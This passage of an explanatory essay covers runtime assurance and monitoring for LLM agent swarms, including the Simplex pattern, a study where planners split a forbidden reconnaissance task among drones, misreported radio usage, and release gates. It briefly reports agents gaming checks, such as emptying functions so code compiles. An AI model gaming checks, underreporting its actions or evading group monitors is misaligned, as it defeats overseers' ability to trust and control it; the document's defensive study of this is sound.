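Another weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while a provider can replace a language model within months. A trial would have to name the model, instructions, tools and permissions it covered, and somebody would have to decide which changes require a new trial. Early-phase trials also do not normally establish that a drug is good enough for general use. That requires larger trials comparing it with existing treatment, and a swarm would similarly need to be compared with a pipeline and with human engineers. The proposal is a sensible way to reject bad tools early, but it could not by itself justify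 relying on a swarm for brakes.

### Checking the swarm or its product

Much of this difficulty disappears if the company can check the brake software without judging the swarm that wrote it. A proof that the routine stays within its own memory is equally valid whether an engineer or a swarm wrote the routine. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof and reliability analysis are practical only if engineers design a system for them, with few components that interact in simple ways. Engineers can often design a brake routine this way, but rarely the swarm that writes it.

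Checking the product is enough for a given property if four conditions hold:

- The product no longer changes after the check.
- People have stated the property correctly and precisely.
- A proof, or a test with a trustworthy oracle, covers the conditions of use well enough for the harm involved.
- The agents cannot influence the check or adapt their work to it.

| What the swarm delivers | Is checking the product enough? |
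|---|---|
| The brake routine | Yes, for properties such as its running time, if the four conditions hold |
| The timing budget | Yes for the total, but only if people have confirmed when the clock starts |
| The hazard analysis | No, because no test or proof can show that the list of causes is complete |
| Decisions by drones in flight | No, because each decision takes effect before anybody can check it |

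For a hazard analysis, it matters how the agents worked, what they read and who looked for omissions. For an operational swarm, engineers have to examine the swarm itself before use and limit what it can do while it runs. Even a good check of one property is not a safety case, which also has to cover properties nobody thought to test.

The invented company gives the assessor a proof that the brake routine always sends its command in time. She asks who wrote the formal statement of the time limit, rather than which agent wrote the routine. She learns that the design agent translated that statement from R1 and that no engineer has read the translation.

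## Monitoring a swarm in operation

An engineer can review and correct the brake team's formal time limit before release, but nobody can do the same for decisions a swarm makes in flight. For such systems, engineers use runtime assurance, which monitors the system in operation against stated properties and switches it to a safe behaviour when it is about to break one.

### The Simplex pattern

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A program called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce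 its subject. The program only had to predict whether a standard recovery, started at that moment, would still clear the ground, and did not have to work out what was wrong with the pilot.

Auto GCAS follows a design called Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller proposes actions, and can be as complex as its designers like because nobody has to prove it safe. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions. If an action looks unsafe, the module hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have shown to be safe. The F-16's pilot filled the role of the high-performance controller, as the agents would in an operational swarm.

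*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Its normal flight software was new and complex, but its second controller used rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old rules can handle.

The guarantee holds whatever the unproved controller does, so engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when that controller changes. This is valuable for agents because a provider's update may alter all of an agent's behaviour. But the guarantee covers only the properties the monitor checks. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the unproved controller, and they advise against runtime assurance where a simple, fully tested controller would suffice, because a monitor adds cost and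 more parts that can fail.

### Three conditions

Instruments must be able to measure the monitored property while the system runs. They can check that the two aircraft stay at least 30 metres apart, but not that the agents cooperate sensibly.

The warning has to come early enough to act on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not broken the rule against hitting walls, but it is about to, whatever anybody does. A monitor must therefore switch while a safe way out still exists. For a vehicle approaching a boundary at speed v that can slow down at rate a, the distance left has to be at least

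v² / 2a

A drone flying at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 5 metres before it starts braking, so the monitor has to trigger at least 17.5 metres before the point where the drone must stop.

Acting too early can also cause problems. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not find the program a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

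Finally, the fallback has to be safe. A drone that can hover may stop in the air, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its fallback might be to circle in a clear area. Auto GCAS's requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

Engineers usually prove that the fallback is safe before the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In such designs, the fallback proposes an escape route, and the monitor accepts it only if a prediction shows it is safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last route that passed. This prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though their controllers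 sometimes gave unsafe commands.

All of this assumes that the monitor and the fallback run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that they must run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee.

### A fallback for the invented brakes

The invented brake controller could use the same pattern. The swarm's brake routine runs on the main computer. The second computer runs a short routine, written and proved by engineers, that makes braking force proportional to pedal travel. A monitor checks whether both pedal sensors have shown a press for 20 milliseconds without a brake command leaving the main computer. If so, the short routine sends its own command within 5 milliseconds. This raises R1's budget from 130 milliseconds to 135, still below the limit of 150.

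This monitor would catch the filter that keeps restarting on a rough road, because it measures whether the command is late, regardless of the cause.

The short fallback routine does not stop the wheels locking, so a car on ice might skid. The monitor also needs both sensors to agree before it triggers the fallback, because otherwise one faulty sensor could make the car brake hard on a motorway when the driver had not touched the pedal. If a sensor fails, the monitor can no longer use the fallback to protect the driver, and the car should warn her.

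### When every vehicle obeys its own rules

A fallback in each vehicle protects that vehicle, but some rules apply to the whole group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones and a ground vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. On each vehicle, a language model plans the tasks while conventional software handles movement and collision avoidance. The mission rules forbid the group from collecting a complete set of information about one protected site without approval.

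In the main scenario, the mission data contain a misleading note, and the planners divide the forbidden job among themselves. One vehicle collects coordinates, another takes pictures, and the other two each collect another kind of information. Each uses a permitted sensor and stays within its own limits, so its monitor correctly reports no violation. The group still breaks the rule, so this is one of the cases Reid and colleagues describe in which safe agents form an unsafe group.

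To check the group's rules, a central monitor needs everybody's actions in a form that a program can read. Each vehicle therefore reports events with a serial number, a time, its own name, the type of event and a few details. The rules are formulas over these events:

| Rule | The swarm has broken it when |
|---|---|
| Protected site | The events in a set period include all four kinds of information about the site, and no approval |
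| Radio use | The data sent by all vehicles in the period add up to more than the mission's limit |
| Restricted zone | A vehicle enters the zone and nobody authorised it in the period before |

No vehicle can check the radio rule alone, because each has data only on its own share of the total. Monitors work at three levels, with one for each vehicle, one for each squad and one for the mission. The mission monitor took only 1.2 milliseconds to evaluate a swarm of 1,000 vehicles.

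### Late and lost messages

A central monitor can be wrong if a message goes missing. If the report about the pictures never arrives, the monitor receives only three kinds of information and the mission appears to comply.

Kekatos and colleagues deal with this by giving each verdict two parts. One is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and the other grades how complete the evidence is. A gap in the serial numbers of a vehicle's messages shows that a message is missing, and a once-a-second clock on the central computer reveals when a vehicle has stopped reporting. If either happens, the monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown". A "violation" stands, because further messages could not undo four observations already received. When a late message arrives, the monitor can replace "unknown" with a definite verdict.

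That reasoning is weakened by the fact that two of the three rules also depend on the absence of an approval. As the formulas are written, losing the message that authorised an entry would make a permitted entry look like a violation. Kekatos and colleagues report no false violations when they repeated a harmless mission with faults, but the faults they describe, a lost observation and a silent vehicle, do not include a lost authorisation. A false violation is less dangerous than a false all-clear, but operators who see many false violations may start to ignore the monitor.

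The central computer also needs a time limit after which it reports a vehicle as silent. Across 300 simulated missions with irregular communications, a 2-second limit produced about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission. A 5-second limit produced about 0.5 and detected a truly silent vehicle in about 4 seconds. A 10-second limit produced none, but detection took about 9 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 40 metres in 4 seconds and 90 metres in 9, so the 10-second limit may detect a silent drone too late.

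The main experiment contained three violations, one for each rule in the table. The last column gives the total number of violations that each arrangement cleared without any warning.

| Monitoring | All messages arrive | One message lost | One vehicle silent | Violations wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle alone | Finds 0 of 3 | Finds 0 of 3 | Finds 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central, ignoring gaps | Finds 3 | Finds 2 | Finds 1 | 3 |
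| Central, tracking gaps | Finds 3 | Finds 2, with 1 unknown | Finds 1, with 2 unknown | 0 |

The gap-tracking monitor withheld the all-clear when evidence was missing, which was its advantage over the other central monitor, although it found no more violations. Across four kinds of mission, it wrongly cleared no violations, while the other two arrangements cleared 18 and 9. In 500 further missions, each with random details and one lost message, the monitor that ignored gaps cleared a real violation every time, and the gap-tracking monitor never did.

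Such perfect scores show that the software follows its own rules. Kekatos and colleagues took the correct answers from a fault-free run of their own monitor, and they warn against reading the results as accuracy in real operations. The rival monitor was also easy to beat because it could not detect missing messages. When the researchers removed either the serial number check or the clock, false all-clears reappeared, so much of the benefit comes from two simple measures that any monitor could adopt.

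The monitor also relies on what each vehicle reports about itself. In an additional experiment, the vehicles reported sending 800 bytes in total, which was under the limit of 900, but they had sent 1,200. Only an independent radio receiver revealed the difference. The monitor gives a verdict but does not take control. A person or another program has to decide what the swarm should do next, so it covers only the monitoring part of a Simplex design.

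### Three drones in a zone

In an invented example, ten drones search a valley for a missing walker, and their agents decide which drone searches where. At most three drones may be in the zone over the rescuers' camp at once, because a falling drone could injure somebody there. At one moment, nine drones report their positions and the tenth report is missing.

| Drones that report being in the zone | Possible total | What counting shows | Verdict under Kekatos and colleagues' rule |
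|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 or 5 | Limit broken | Violation |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | Nobody can tell | Unknown |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Limit kept | Unknown |

In the last row, the swarm complies wherever the tenth drone is, but the general rule changes every verdict of compliance to "unknown" if a report is missing. A monitor written for this limit could return fewer unknowns by counting the drones confirmed in the zone (c) and the missing reports (m). The swarm has broken the limit if c > 3 and kept it if c + m ≤ 3. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

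The drone's last known position can reduce the uncertainty further. If the tenth drone was 200 metres outside the zone when it last reported, and can fly at most 15 metres a second, it cannot reach the zone within 13 seconds of that report. After that, the monitor has to treat it as possibly inside.

If the limit is three drones and three are in the zone, but the tenth might be there too, the company can order one of the three to leave. That brings the total to at most three, wherever the tenth is, but the limit may already have been exceeded for several seconds. Relying on the drones to prevent this themselves would not be enough, because two drones could each detect two others in the zone and both fly in, bringing the total to four.

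In a safer design, a small program issues at most three permits at a time to enter the zone. The drones' conventional flight software stops any drone without a permit 17.5 metres outside the zone. A drone that goes silent keeps its permit until somebody locates it. A lost message can therefore delay a drone, but it cannot let a fourth into the zone.

The fallback needs the same care. Many drones return to their starting point when they lose radio contact, which may be safe for each drone individually. But if the shortest way back crosses the camp, a radio failure would send all ten through the zone. Their software should make them land or hover where they are, far enough apart, or fly back around the zone. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts between components, which offers a way to reason about such cases.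 Each drone's contract would have to cover its fallback as well as its normal flight.

### Safety filters and the stability of the group

Switching to a fallback can be abrupt. A safety filter instead changes a proposed command as little as possible. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive or zero whenever the system is safe, and the filter chooses the command closest to the proposal for which

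dh/dt ≥ −αh

so that h may shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. For a drone outside a forbidden zone, h can be its distance from the boundary. With α set to 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at no more than half its distance per second. If an agent proposes 10 metres a second, the filter leaves the command alone until the drone is 20 metres away. At 10 metres it allows 5 metres a second, and at 2 metres it allows 1. A real filter must also take account of how hard the drone can brake.

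*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) surveys the use of language models in control systems. It finds that designers mostly use a language model as a slow supervisor, which sets goals or limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. The more directly the model controls the machine, the weaker the guarantees become.

Du and Chan identify one arrangement that offers a real safety guarantee for groups of machines today, in which "the filter owns safety, the LLM only proposes". They cite SwarmGPT, where an optimisation program corrects flight paths that a language model has planned for a drone display, and SkySim, which has a guard against collisions. The filter limits the effect of a bad proposal even if nobody knows how often the model makes one. This is important because nobody can yet put a reliable bound on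 a language model's errors. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities do not reveal its error rate.

A swarm can avoid collisions and still fail to work as a group. Suppose six drones agree on a height, with each moving gradually towards the heights of the drones it exchanges messages with. They settle on the average as long as messages pass both ways and the links connect all six, directly or through other drones. If an agent drops the only link between two groups of three to save radio traffic, one group might settle at 40 metres and the other at 60. The swarm then no longer has a common height, even though no drone has hit anything and no filter has acted.

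Engineers call this a question of collective stability. Du and Chan report that language models already coordinate many groups of robots and vehicles, but that almost none of this work certifies that the group will still agree when a model changes the links or roles within it. For the six drones, a program could reject any change that would split the network. Agreement is harder to define for agents that exchange sentences instead of heights. They do not claim to have covered everything and may have missed some certificates, but Du and Chan found the same gap in each of the several fields they searched.

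### Gates for a development swarm

A development swarm can have a similar safeguard. A release gate is a program that holds an artefact back until it passes a fixed set of checks. Sha's example of an untrusted sorting program shows how to build one:

1. The untrusted program may change the order of the items in a list, but may not add, delete or alter any.
2. A simple, proved program reads through the result once to check that it is in order.
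3. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead.

The restriction in step 1 matters as much as the check in step 2, because an agent could otherwise pass the check by emptying the list, since an empty list is always in order. The agents that rewrote Bun took a similar shortcut when they emptied functions to make the code compile.

For the invented brake company, the agents propose, the gate decides, and the last approved version is the fallback:

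| Artefact | What the gate checks | What stays in force if a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brake routine | Proof that it stays within its memory, longest running time, tests that the agents have not seen | The last approved routine |
| Interface | Every assumption has a matching guarantee, and R1's delays total at most 150 milliseconds | The last approved interface |
| Requirement | It has a number, a unit, a start event and a link to a test | The last approved requirement |

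The checks should be deterministic, so that the same artefact always gets the same result. A reviewing agent may raise an objection, but its approval should not let an artefact through the gate. The agents must not be able to alter the gate or its log. Engineers can then spend their limited reviewing time on what the checks cannot cover.

Checking an artefact at a gate is easier than monitoring a system in flight, because the artefact does not change during the check, and the check can take all night. But the conditions for a Simplex design still apply. If agents can read one another's drafts, the coding agent may build on an interface that the gate later rejects, too late to save that work. Agents should use only released versions, or mark whatever depends on a draft.

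Keeping the last approved version is not always safe. The old brake routine expects a pedal reading every 5 milliseconds, but the new interface supplies one every 15. If the gate releases the interface but rejects the routine written for it, the old routine will run with the wrong sensor timing. The gate should release or reject artefacts that depend on each other as a set. If the rejected change fixes a dangerous fault in cars already on the road, keeping the old version leaves that fault in place, and somebody has to decide quickly what to do about those cars.

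### Requirements that trip no monitor

Sha's sorting example works well partly because everybody knows what a sorted list is. The brake company can't be as sure that R1 is right. If the design agent writes R1 so that its clock starts too late, the requirement still has a number, a unit, a start event and a test, so it passes the gate. The gate will then accept routines that are too slow, and a monitor in the car that starts timing at the same late moment won't flag them.

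An operational swarm can have the same problem. Suppose the rescuers move their camp 100 metres up the valley and nobody redraws the zone. The permit program still keeps all but three drones out of the old zone, every report is present and every verdict is correct, but eight drones fly over the camp. More reliable messages or a better proof of the monitor would not help, because the mistake is in what people asked it to check.

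Validation is meant to find such mistakes, and records from normal use can help. Auto GCAS records every recovery it starts, but a wrong requirement may never trigger a recovery, so the brake company would also have to record ordinary braking. Those records might show many drivers pressing the pedal a second time, harder, soon after the brakes engage. No monitor would have raised an alarm, but an engineer who saw that pattern would have good reason to ask what R1 left out.
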